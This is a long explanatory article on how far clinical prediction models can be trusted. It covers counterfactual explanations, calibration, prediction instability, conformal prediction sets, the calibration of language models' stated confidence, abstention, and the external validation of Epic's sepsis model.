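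### Changing the prediction or changing the outcome

Karimi and colleagues' method would allow filtering out the ward patient's lactate, because it requires only that an action respect the causal links between the inputs and switch off the alarm. In *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) call switching off the alarm "acceptance" and distinguish it from "improvement", a change in the real outcome.

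König and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses a model to turn away visitors who probably have Covid. A visitor with a cough could take cough drops and get in while still infected. Their method allows only actions on causes of the outcome, such as vaccination, and looks for the least burdensome one that gives the person a chosen probability of a better outcome.

The researchers compared the methods on four simulated datasets, one modelled on a real Covid screening tool. In the three where a person could get a better prediction without improving, ordinary counterfactuals and Karimi and colleagues' approach led to real improvement in close to 0% of cases. The new method reliably led to improvement, though its actions took more effort. Its advice nearly always still worked after the researchers refitted the predictor, while the other methods' advice often did not. The experiments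 assumed correct causal knowledge, and getting that knowledge is the hardest part of using the method.

One of their proofs shows that a good prediction model stays accurate after an action if the action changes only causes of the outcome and no unmeasured factor affects both the inputs and the outcome. Under these conditions, a lower predicted risk means a lower average risk for similar patients. The ward formula cannot meet these conditions in the invented causal model, because lactate and breathing rate are signs of the infection and nobody can change the patient's age.

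Bad advice can also damage the model. In *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) study what happens when many people follow recourse advice and the developer then retrains the model. Advice that ignores causes encourages people to game the model, which makes its predictions less accurate, and retraining then makes the advice useless. Their experiments used credit data and a simple linear predictor, but the same could happen on a ward. If staff sedated every patient who set off the alarm, the new records would include many slow-breathing patients who deteriorated, and a retrained model would give breathing rate a different weight.

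Model counterfactuals are still useful. König and colleagues point out that someone who wants to contest a decision needs an explanation that reflects the model, even if it names something nobody can change. For example, if a hospital turned a visitor away because of a spurious link with their country of origin, the visitor would want to know that. A doctor who suspects a false alarm would need the same kind of explanation.

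### Counterfactual diagnosis

Richens and colleagues applied patient counterfactuals to diagnosis. In their example, an elderly smoker reports chest pain, nausea and fatigue. A program that ranks diseases by probability might put emphysema, a lung disease, near the top because it is common among elderly smokers. But emphysema is unlikely to have caused these symptoms, and a good doctor would suggest something that could have, such as angina.

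Expected disablement is the expected number of the patient's symptoms that curing a disease would remove. In an invented example, emphysema has a probability of 70%, and curing it in someone who has it would remove 0.1 of these symptoms on average, so it scores 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. Angina has a probability of 40%, and curing it would remove 1.5 symptoms on average, so it scores 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 and ranks first. A second measure, expected sufficiency, is the expected number of symptoms that would remain if every other possible cause were gone. The two measures gave almost identical results.

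The researchers tested the idea on 1,671 written cases. Both ways of ranking used the same network of diseases, risk factors and symptoms. The researchers also gave each of 44 doctors at least 50 of the cases. A doctor's diagnosis counted as correct if the true disease was on the doctor's list, and the program had to give a list of the same length.

| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Doctors | 71.40% |
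| Program, ranking by probability | 72.52% |
| Program, ranking by expected sufficiency | 77.26% |

The counterfactual ranking placed the true disease higher in 24.7% of cases and lower in 1.9%, with larger gains for rare diseases. The accuracy of the top diagnosis rose by only 2.5 points, so most of the benefit was in the rest of the list, which matters when a doctor is deciding what else to test for. A 2021 author correction fixed errors in the table of ranking positions, among other things, and according to it the data are now public.

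The test cases may have favoured the method. Doctors wrote each one to show a typical presentation of a chosen disease, so the true disease nearly always explained the symptoms. Real patients often have several illnesses and unrelated complaints. The network also assumes that diseases cause symptoms independently and that a disease never removes a symptom. But the doctors could read free-text notes that the program did not receive, which should have helped them.

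Even a perfect version would only identify which disease to treat. It imagines a cure without saying whether any available drug would provide one.

Some later work uses counterfactuals about the model instead of the patient. Jordan and Shetty (2025) trained a text model to "forget" the concept of chest pain and measured how much its predicted diagnoses changed. They correctly describe the result as a causal effect, but the effect is on the model's output, so it does not show what would happen if a patient's chest pain went away.

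### A proposed step towards treatment plans

Sin and Toutounchian (2025), in *Towards Personalized Treatment Plan*, open by asking whether a person with lung cancer would have it if they had never smoked, which is a patient counterfactual. They describe Pearl's three steps but point out that a causal model is hard to build when there are many variables. They then simplify the problem to finding the nearest counterfactual for a model that sorts people into two classes, so the rest of the paper is about model counterfactuals.

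SSBA takes pairs of correctly classified people, one from each class, and repeatedly halves the line between them until it finds where the prediction changes. After collecting thousands of these boundary points, it discards any that break the user's constraints, for example by lowering the patient's age, and returns the one closest to the patient. If no point has the same fixed characteristics as the patient, the method moves only the continuous inputs towards the boundary, by up to 20% each.

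The experiments measured running time and distance. On a heart disease dataset with 13 inputs, SSBA's altered records were an average of 6.5 units from a neural network's boundary, compared with 11.8 for an established program called Alibi. These records had moved towards the boundary but did not have to cross it, so the result does not even show that the prediction changed. On artificial data with 20 inputs and no constraints, Alibi found closer counterfactuals than SSBA.

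The treatment plan appears only as future work. Sin and Toutounchian intend to use the altered records to direct a patient towards the "no disease" class, and to have a language model suggest actions that would change the inputs. That reading depends on several assumptions the experiments do not test:

- Each input can change without affecting the others.
- An action exists that produces the change and does nothing else that matters.
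- Moving a record across the model's boundary makes the patient healthier.
- The smallest change to the record is the best treatment.

The heart disease data show how easily a counterfactual can fail as treatment advice. One input is the maximum heart rate a person reaches, which heart disease can lower. Raising that number in the record might change the prediction, but a drug that made the heart beat faster would not cure the disease.

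To justify reading a counterfactual as treatment advice, researchers would first need a causal diagram that includes the outcome, the treatments patients had already received and why doctors chose them. They would then need evidence about a named treatment, ideally from a randomised trial. *From virtual pregnancy to digital twin obstetrics*, a 2026 review, lists methods to use when no trial is available. One is target-trial emulation, in which researchers analyse existing records as if they came from a specified trial. Finally, they would have to test whether patients who follow the advice do better. Even then the evidence would mostly be about averages because, as Sin and Toutounchian acknowledge, nobody can observe the same person both with and without a treatment.

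### Whether people make this mistake

There is direct evidence that lay people read counterfactuals as advice. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. One group considered nine factors, such as having an advanced degree, owning an office plant or renting a penthouse. A second group also learned that an AI system had used these factors to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group also read a counterfactual for each factor, such as that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant.

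The third group was significantly more willing to recommend that Tom act on the factors. The prediction alone did not significantly change the advice. The counterfactuals did not change how well people thought the factors predicted salary, which suggests that the wording led people to see the factors as causes. In a second experiment, telling people that AI systems capture correlations, which are not necessarily causal, weakened the effect.

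The evidence about clinicians is much weaker. Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022) warn in *To explain or not to explain?* that clinicians might wrongly assume causality when they see an explanation, but did not measure how often this happens. *Causality in Explainable AI*, from the British research hub CHAI, describes how it could happen. If an explanation lists low blood pressure as the main reason for a sepsis alert, a clinician may conclude that sepsis caused the drop in blood pressure. Medical training should protect doctors from absurd advice such as sedating the ward patient, but it offers less protection when the suggested change sounds like good medicine, such as lowering potassium.

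### A checklist and some wording

Before showing a counterfactual to a clinician or patient, a developer can ask:

1. Is each changed input a cause of the outcome, a sign of the illness or a record of treatment?
2. What action would produce the change, and what else would that action do?
3. Did patients with this value receive different care in the data?
4. Does evidence from outside the model show that the action helps patients like this one?

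Unless the answer to the last question is yes, the display should describe only the model.

| Implies an effect | Describes the model |
|---|---|
| Slowing the breathing to 19 would cut the risk to 28%. | The model would have given 28% to a record with a breathing rate of 19 and the same lactate and age. |
| High lactate is putting this patient at risk. | Lactate adds 1.5 to this patient's score, compared with a well 60-year-old. |
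| A lower vasopressor dose would improve survival. | The model predicts more deaths at higher doses, which doctors give to the sickest patients. |

A warning probably works best when it names the input. For example, *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, a study of live births after fertility treatment, warns that the importance of embryo quality or the woman's age in its model is not evidence that changing either would change the chance of a birth. On the ward, the warning could read, "This does not show that slowing the breathing would help." If a trial supports treating the infection, the display should cite the trial separately, because the counterfactual adds nothing to that evidence.

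## Stating how reliable the prediction is for this patient

A display that describes only the model doesn't show the doctor how far to trust its 60% prediction for this patient. Reliability can mean four different things, and a prediction can do well on one and badly on another. The table illustrates them with invented results for the 80-year-old on the ward.

| What the doctor may be asking | Answer for this patient |
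|---|---|
| Do patients with a predicted 60% deteriorate 60% of the time? | Yes, 60 out of 100 did last year |
| Would a model built on other patients' records give a similar figure? | Only roughly, because such models give anything from 35% to 78% |
| Is this patient unlike those in the training data? | No, similar patients are common there |
| Is the outcome itself uncertain? | Yes, 40 out of 100 such patients stay well |

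### Whether 60% means 60 out of 100

To check calibration, a hospital groups past patients by predicted risk and counts how many in each group deteriorated. Suppose it does this for 800 patients, 50 of whom had just had a seizure.

| Predicted risk | All patients who deteriorated | After a recent seizure | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 of 500 (10%) | 1 of 10 (10%) | 49 of 490 (10%) |
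| 30% | 60 of 200 (30%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 58 of 180 (32%) |
| 60% | 60 of 100 (60%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 58 of 80 (73%) |

The expected calibration error, a common summary, averages the gaps between predicted and observed rates, weighted by group size. It is 0 for all 800 patients together but 28 percentage points for the 50 who had a seizure. A predicted 60% is 50 points too high for patients who had a seizure and 13 points too low for the others, and these errors cancel out when the two groups are combined.

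The hospital would discover this only if it recorded seizures and checked them. Even then, 2 patients out of 20 is weak evidence, because the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 32%. In *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023) suggest that good calibration in every smaller subgroup of patients may be unattainable unless the dataset is extremely large.

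A well-calibrated model also isn't necessarily useful. Of the 800 patients, 170 deteriorated, so a model that gave every patient a 21% risk would be well calibrated but no help in deciding whom to see first.

Errors that affect all patients are easier to correct. Recalibration uses recent outcomes to shift or stretch all the predictions without changing how patients rank by risk. In *MedJev* (2026), a medical language model predicted an average risk of death in hospital of 31%, but 2.6% of patients died. Recalibration cut the expected calibration error from 28.6 points to 0.7 and left the model's AUC unchanged. But settings fitted on one benchmark did not consistently work on another. An intensive care model in *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) still gave predictions that were too extreme on data from other hospitals.

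### Whether another sample would give the same figure

Nobody can go back and build the ward model from different patients, but a developer can imitate this by resampling. Riley and Collins examined the approach in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods* (2023), and it works as follows:

1. Draw patients at random from the original dataset, returning each one before the next draw, until the new dataset is as large as the original. Some patients will appear several times and others not at all.
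2. Build a new model on this dataset in exactly the same way as the first, including any step that chooses the inputs.
3. Use the new model to predict the risk for the patient in question.
4. Repeat at least 200 times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the predictions.

Riley, Pate and colleagues applied this to a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. They built it once on all 40,830 patients in a dataset and once on a random 500 of them, 35 of whom had died.

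| | Built on 40,830 patients | Built on 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Range for a patient with a predicted 20% | 15% to 25% | about 0% to 80% |
| Average change in a patient's prediction after refitting | 0.3 points | 2.3 points |
| Largest average change for any patient | 2.7 points | 14 points |

The small model has a slightly higher AUC, but some patients with a predicted risk of 20% had a 15% to 20% chance of falling below a 10% treatment threshold when the model was refitted. AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients, so it can stay steady while individual predictions change a lot.

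The most direct way to make a patient's prediction more stable is to use a larger dataset. Another is to average many refitted models. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) found this the most stable of three approaches on simulated data and three clinical datasets. However, an average of hundreds of models is harder to explain than a single formula.

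Resampling cannot show how much a prediction depends on the choice of method and hospital, because all the refitted models use the same method and the same hospital's records. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) measured this additional uncertainty in models that estimate the chance that an ovarian tumour is cancerous. They used 594 combinations of statistical method, way of measuring the tumour or filling in missing data, and hospital. They fitted models for each combination on 100 random samples and applied the resulting 59,400 models to the same 100 patients.

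The middle 95% of a patient's estimates spanned 4 percentage points on average when only the sample of 10,000 patients varied, and 39 points when everything varied. At the usual 10% threshold for surgery, the share of models that disagreed with the majority rose from 1% to 11%. The average AUC was 0.93 in both cases. Some of the 59,400 models were poor, which widens the range, but all of them used the same six inputs, which narrows it. The samples of 10,000 came from synthetic data modelled on about 1,000 real patients.

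A similar gap appears in QRISK3, which British doctors use to estimate the risk of heart disease and stroke. *Do population-level risk prediction models that use routinely collected health data* examined it in 3.6 million patients. Once the researchers allowed for differences between general practices, most patients with a predicted risk of 10% had risks between 7.2% and 13.7%. Doctors typically use 10% as the threshold for prescribing statins.

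### A range of 35% to 78% and a threshold of 30%

The 80-year-old's range lies entirely above the alert threshold. Almost any refitted model would have set off the alarm, so instability gives the doctor no reason to ignore the alarm. A patient with a range of 25% to 40% has a much more precise prediction, but only some refitted models would have set off the alarm. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* makes the same point about statins. With a 10% threshold, a range of 30% to 95% may be acceptable, while the narrower 5% to 30% may not. Whether the instability matters also depends on the decision. If the hospital moved patients to intensive care at a predicted 50%, the 80-year-old's range would straddle that threshold.

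When a range straddles the threshold, the doctor can look at how many of the refitted models put the risk on each side. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, suggest that a split such as 60% below and 40% above might justify another test. They also show that refitting can change the best single estimate. One man wanted a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer was at least 5%. The fitted formula gave 5.1%, but the average over the refitted models was 4.7%, which pointed to no biopsy, though few decisions should rest on a difference that small.

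Researchers disagree about whether to show such ranges. Riley, Collins and colleagues want every model to supply them, partly because a single figure doesn't show how little data it may be based on. They describe a member of a patient group for Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, whose family was told by a consultant that the chance of survival was 70%. This person later thought that knowing the uncertainty might have changed the treatment, and called telling patients about it "ethically mandatory".

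Opponents reply that 60% already expresses uncertainty, since nobody knows whether this patient will be one of the 60 in 100 who have the outcome or one of the 40 who don't. They argue that a range around it adds a second layer of uncertainty that many people find hard to understand, and that it may make patients anxious and reduce their trust in the doctor. They also argue that a doctor who has to act now can do no better than use the best single estimate. Riley, Collins and colleagues accept much of this and do not recommend showing ranges to every patient by default.

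The range may also be far too narrow, as the ovarian cancer models suggest. A doctor who sees "35% to 78%" could reasonably take those figures as the limits of what is plausible, but they reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of sample. Barreñada and colleagues still think a model can be worth using when individual estimates are this uncertain, if decisions based on it improve outcomes across the population. For the ward alarm, the most useful display is probably a short statement of whether the range crosses the threshold, with the figures and an explanation of what they leave out available on request.

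UCSF's *Transforming Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a registered randomised trial, tests whether ranges improve clinicians' decisions. Clinicians receive written cases with simulated AI predictions, with or without 95% intervals. Half of the predictions are deliberately misleading, so the trial can show whether an interval makes clinicians more cautious about the misleading ones.

### Patients unlike those in the training data

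A formula returns a risk even for patients unlike those in its training data. If the ward model's training data covered ages 50 to 95, the model would still give a risk for a 30-year-old by extending a straight line beyond those ages. A program can warn about this by checking each input against the range in the training data. It should also check combinations, because a lactate of 9 and a breathing rate of 10 might each occur in the data but never in the same patient. Resampling is not enough to detect the problem, because all the refitted formulas extend the same kind of straight line and can agree with each other while being wrong.

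The effective sample size is the number of people with a patient's characteristics that a researcher would have to follow to estimate that patient's risk as precisely as the model does. For the 80-year-old, whose range is 35% to 78%, it is about 18. Barreñada and colleagues suggest, as a starting point, withholding predictions with an effective sample size below 10. This rule would mostly affect people with rare combinations of characteristics, who may have the most to gain from better data.

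These checks cover only what the model records. The patient who has just had a seizure would trigger no warning, because their age is ordinary and their lactate and breathing rate are fairly common. Checks on photographs can have the same problem. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) cites earlier research that found skin classifiers do worse on patients' own photographs than on clinicians', mainly because the mix of skin conditions differs, not because the image quality is poorer. A warning about blur or bad lighting would therefore miss most of the problem.

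### When the outcome itself is uncertain

Even a perfectly estimated 60% probability leaves the doctor unsure what will happen. In the heart attack model built on 40,830 patients, the eight inputs explained about 21% of the variation in who died, and data from more patients would not have reduced the other 79%.

This uncertainty, which statisticians call irreducible, is fixed only for a given set of inputs. In the calibration table, asking about seizures divides the patients at 60% into a group at 10% and a group at 73%. Calculations on the existing three inputs could not have shown that seizures were worth asking about.

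Some outcomes are uncertain because experts disagree about the diagnosis. Dolphin and Knowles used photographs of 78 patients, each assessed by three dermatologists. A dermatologist's first choice matched the leading diagnosis of the other two 28.6% of the time. The best AI model they tested, Gemini 3 Flash, matched 29.1% of the time. Their selection method favoured difficult cases, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary ones. When experts disagree this much, a model that gives a 60% probability of eczema is partly predicting what a panel would diagnose. Asking more dermatologists would measure the disagreement more precisely but would not show who was right.

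### Prediction sets

Instead of one diagnosis with a percentage, a program can give a list that contains the true diagnosis at a stated rate, such as 90% of cases. Conformal prediction is a way of building such lists from almost any model that outputs probabilities:

1. Set aside 99 past patients with confirmed diagnoses, none of whom the developer used to train the model.
2. Give each patient a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. If it gave the true diagnosis 70%, the score is 0.30.
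3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new patient, keep every diagnosis with a score of 0.85 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%.

If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, the score for the true diagnosis is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the sorted order. It therefore has a 90% chance of falling in the first 90 places, in which case the list includes the true diagnosis. This holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, though a poor model produces longer lists. *Integrating conformal prediction with machine learning for uncertainty-aware risk stratification* uses the same score for coronary artery disease.

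Suppose a patient has collapsed, and the model assigns probabilities of 60% to a seizure, 30% to syncope and 10% to a psychogenic seizure. The list contains the first two, so syncope is the foil, and the doctor needs to know why the model favours a seizure over syncope. The explanation can divide the margin between them, 0.69 in log-odds, among the findings. If the list had contained only "seizure", the doctor would have less need for a contrast unless they had another diagnosis in mind.

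Some lists show which test to do next. In *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), the list for one breast cancer patient contained an "indeterminate" category and two subtypes that differ in their level of HER2, a protein that affects the choice of treatment. The doctor could see that the HER2 level was unresolved and that the tumour needed more laboratory tests. Across four tasks, the list contained the right answer in 79.7% of the cases where the model's top choice was wrong. That figure depends on the length of the lists, since a list of every possible diagnosis would score 100%.

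Lists can also include diagnoses that no expert would consider. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared lists for cervical cell images with the labels several experts gave each image. The lists reliably contained the true class but often included unlikely ones too.

The method works less well for the ward model because it has only two outcomes. With the same 15% cut-off, every patient with a predicted risk between 15% and 85% would get the list "deteriorates or stays well". *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC*, a study of lung cancer treatment, recommends reading such a list as a sign that the measurements are not enough to tell which outcome will occur. The patient may need closer monitoring or another test, but the list is not a reason to change treatment.

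### What the 90% does not promise

The guarantee is an average over patients. Suppose 900 out of 1,000 patients have common conditions and their lists contain the true diagnosis 95% of the time, while the lists for the 100 patients with rare conditions contain it 45% of the time. The overall rate is 90%, but a doctor who reads that as this patient's own chance would underestimate it for a common condition and overestimate it for a rare one.

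The coverage guarantee is also an average over possible sets of calibration patients, and a hospital usually has only one set. In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) repeated the calibration many times on images of bowel tissue. With 10 calibration images and a 90% target, 19% of the calibrations produced lists that contained the correct answer less than 85% of the time. With 200 images, none did. By the same theory, calibrating on the 99 patients in the example leaves about a 6% chance of falling below 85%.

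The argument about the hundredth patient fails under distribution shift, when new patients differ from those the hospital used for calibration. If a clinic starts to see many more unusual collapses, its lists might contain the correct diagnosis only 75% of the time while the display still shows 90%. The clinic could detect the drop only by checking the lists against newly confirmed diagnoses.

A list also doesn't account for harm. If the diagnosis at 10% had been a dangerous heart rhythm instead of a psychogenic seizure, the program would still have left it off the list, though a doctor would want to rule it out first. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) proposes lists that limit harm as well as error. To limit how often one dangerous condition is missed, a hospital needs enough confirmed cases of it. With the method above, it needs at least 19 to guarantee missing no more than 5% on average,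 and at least 99 to guarantee missing no more than 1%. With fewer, it could meet the guarantee only by listing the condition for every patient.

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, question whether these lists help people decide, because it is unclear how the stated rate relates to the decision maker's goals. The list "seizure or syncope" also hides that the model gave one diagnosis twice the probability of the other. Showing the probabilities beside the list avoids this, provided they are well calibrated.

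### The confidence that language models state

If a doctor asks a language model how sure it is, it will give a percentage, but that percentage is also generated text and needs the same calibration check as any other prediction. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, gave six models 2,000 medical exam questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties, and asked them to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The table shows four of the models.

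| Model | Correct answers | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 6.0 points |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 6.3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 9.4 points |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 12.7 points |

Gemini 2.5 was nearly as accurate as GPT-5 but more overconfident. Calibration error also varied by subject, from 4.1 points for skin questions to 14.1 for social and preventive medicine, so one overall figure would mislead a doctor who works in public health. With only 100 questions per specialty, even a perfectly calibrated model would show some error by chance, so the true figures are probably somewhat lower.

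Good calibration on written questions about skin does not carry over to skin photographs. When Dolphin and Knowles asked three models to rate their confidence from 1 to 5, the ratings were too high and at most weakly related to case difficulty. They tested cheaper models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so flagship models may do better.

A developer can sometimes read the probability that a model assigned to its answer while generating it, instead of asking the model how confident it is. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (2025) found these probabilities better calibrated than stated confidence for every model it tested, though the difference was tiny for GPT-4o. Some companies do not provide these probabilities for their models.

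A model's stated confidence seems least reliable when it should be low. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, gave five models 500 exam questions. GPT-5 answered 83% correctly, with an average stated confidence of 81%. They then replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose that option only 19% of the time, and its average confidence fell only to 69%. The best of the five, GPT-4o, chose it 38% of the time. This test is a little unfair, because the questions still contained all the clinical facts. A model that could work out the missing answer might reasonably have picked the closest remaining option.

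### Abstaining and referring the case to a clinician

A system can also abstain by withholding a prediction it cannot support and leaving the case to a clinician. The clinicians in Tonekaboni and colleagues' study wanted a rule like this, based on a certainty score. But a rule that hid every prediction near 50% would hide some of the most important alarms. A well-calibrated, stable 50% is a reliable prediction about an uncertain outcome, and on a ward with a 30% alarm threshold, a doctor should see the patient. Better reasons to abstain are a prediction range that crosses the threshold, too few similar patients, or a long list of possible diagnoses.

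Language models differ widely in when they abstain. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Qwen 3.8 27B the same 50 synthetic cases, revealing 25%, 50%, 75% and then all of the evidence. At each stage, a model could diagnose, ask for one more finding or refer the case to a clinician. The models disagreed on what to do in 137 of the 200 combinations of case and stage. With all the evidence, Gemini gave a diagnosis in 92% of cases, while Qwen asked for another finding in half of them, even though none remained.

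Letting Qwen ask for a finding did not clearly help either. Qwen made a diagnosis 68% of the time after receiving the finding it had chosen, compared with 57% after a randomly chosen one. The difference was borderline statistically significant, and the chosen findings did not reliably lead to more correct diagnoses. Giving Qwen the option to ask, rather than only to diagnose or abstain, prevented some wrong diagnoses but also some correct ones.

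Whether a model abstains can depend as much on the prompt as on the case. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), the model Qwen3-14B abstained on 22% of questions when the prompt contained only instructions, and on about 1% when it also included a few examples. A hospital that relies on a model to decide when to abstain should therefore retest it after any change to the prompt.

Abstention protects patients only if clinicians then decide as well as they would have without the system. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (2025) tested this in a user study in which 259 clinicians diagnosed and treated hospital patients. Their accuracy was 66% without AI, 56% when they saw inaccurate AI predictions, and 64% when the system hid those predictions and told them it had. The margins of error are about ten points either way, but the pattern suggests that hiding a wrong prediction restores most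 of the lost accuracy. The abstention rule must first catch the wrong prediction, though, and a rule based on the range, the training data and the threshold would not withhold the seizure patient's 60%.

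## Stating the conditions under which the model fails

Automatic checks miss the seizure patient, so the doctor needs a warning from someone who has already found that the model fails after a seizure. Such a warning, or failure statement, gives the condition, how much worse the model performs under it, and how the user can recognise it.

A statement of when the model fails should name a condition the doctor can check. "Performance may vary between populations" is true of every model and names no such condition. For the invented ward, a usable statement might read, "After a recent seizure, predicted risks are far too high. Of 20 such patients with a predicted risk of 60%, 2 deteriorated. Check the notes for a seizure in the past few hours." The count lets the doctor see how little evidence the warning rests on. Other statements might name a setting such as intensive care, an input such as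 a missing blood test, or a time such as the first hour after arrival. If only a programmer could detect the condition, the display has to detect it for the doctor.

### How prevalence changes what an alert means

An alert can become less reliable simply because fewer of a hospital's patients have the condition. Suppose a model flags 80% of patients who have the condition (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 90% of the others unflagged (its specificity). The table shows results for 1,000 patients at each of two hospitals.

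| | 20% have the condition | 2% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 200 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 160 | 16 |
| False alerts | 80 | 98 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 67% | 14% |

At both hospitals, an alert multiplies the odds of the condition by eight (80% sensitivity ÷ 10% false-positive rate). The odds rise from 1:4 to 2:1 at the first hospital and from 1:49 to about 1:6 at the second. For 67% of alerts to be right at the second hospital, the model could raise only eight false alerts among the 980 patients without the condition, which requires a specificity above 99%. The failure statement for the second hospital could be that about one alert in seven is right.

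Sensitivity and specificity also change from place to place. In *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models*, Wan, Caffo and Vedula (2022) argue that testing a model on new patients helps explain it by showing where its predictions are wrong. They list five ways the new patients can differ from the original ones: period, place, data collection method, severity of illness, and length of follow-up. Developers can use this list to plan tests, since a model that still works at the same hospital a year later may fail at another.

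A clinical prediction model can perform much worse at a hospital other than the one where it was trained. In *Data-driven prediction of continuous renal replacement therapy survival*, Zamanzadeh, Feng and colleagues (2024) built a model to predict which patients would survive this therapy, a slow form of dialysis for people too ill for the ordinary kind. About half of the adults who start it die. Trained on patients from UCLA, the model had an AUC of 0.835 on other UCLA patients and 0.633 on patients from Cedars-Sinai, another large hospital in Los Angeles. A model trained at Cedars-Sinai also did worse at UCLA.

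Zamanzadeh and colleagues suspect the cause was differences in how the hospitals collected data, since UCLA had more laboratory results. When Cedars-Sinai did not record an input, the program filled it in with a typical UCLA value. A doctor at Cedars-Sinai would still have seen an ordinary-looking prediction. For the doctor to notice this failure, the display would have to show how many inputs the program had filled in.

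### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known case of a clinical model failing outside its developer's tests is the sepsis model that Epic Systems, whose record software many US hospitals use, released in 2018. Every 15 minutes, it gave each patient a score from 0 to 100, calculated with a form of logistic regression. Healthcare Innovation reports that Epic built it on data from more than 400,000 patient visits or stays at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

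In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), University of Michigan researchers tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, much lower than Epic had reported. With an alert at a score of 6 or more, it flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. About 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis whose doctors had not given antibiotics in time, the group an early warning could have helped most.

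Epic and the researchers disagreed partly about what counts as sepsis. One of the researchers told IHPI, in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which are imprecise about whether and when sepsis began. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. Epic replied, as Healthcare IT News reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses because it would reduce false alarms. But the model already missed 67% of cases, and a higher threshold would have missed more.

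In a 2023 study of nine hospitals, the Epic sepsis model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, possibly because sepsis is harder to recognise in patients who are already very ill (Michigan Medicine, *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*). A hospital could have used this finding to judge its own risk before installing the model.

These numbers describe the first version. Epic released a second version in 2022, which uses many small decision trees and can be retrained by each hospital on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had retrained it. To compare the sites, the researchers set each one's threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases.

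| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Share of flagged patients who develop sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of a reliable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

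The second version did better than the first at every site. The first had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84, and at most 14% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis. As of August 2025, however, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version.

The table also shows that the share of flagged patients who develop sepsis depends on specificity as well as prevalence. Sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth as at Michigan, yet a larger share of MetroHealth's flagged patients developed it, because the specificity there was 96% instead of 83%. With Michigan's specificity, only about 6% of MetroHealth's flagged patients would have had sepsis. The thresholds differ so much that a hospital using another's could miss many more cases than it expected. Wong and colleagues found that the model performed better where more of the sepsis began before patients reached a ward,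 so they recommend that each hospital test it on its own patients.

The last row of the table describes a failure that a clinician can easily notice. During a patient's first hour, the model is unreliable without a complete blood count, a routine test of blood cells, so Epic advises ignoring the score until the result arrives. Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis during that wait. If we count them as missed, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's sepsis cases instead of 60%. An earlier warning was hardly possible for those patients, but a nurse should not take the lack of an alert in the first hour as reassurance.

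### Counting patients or counting alerts

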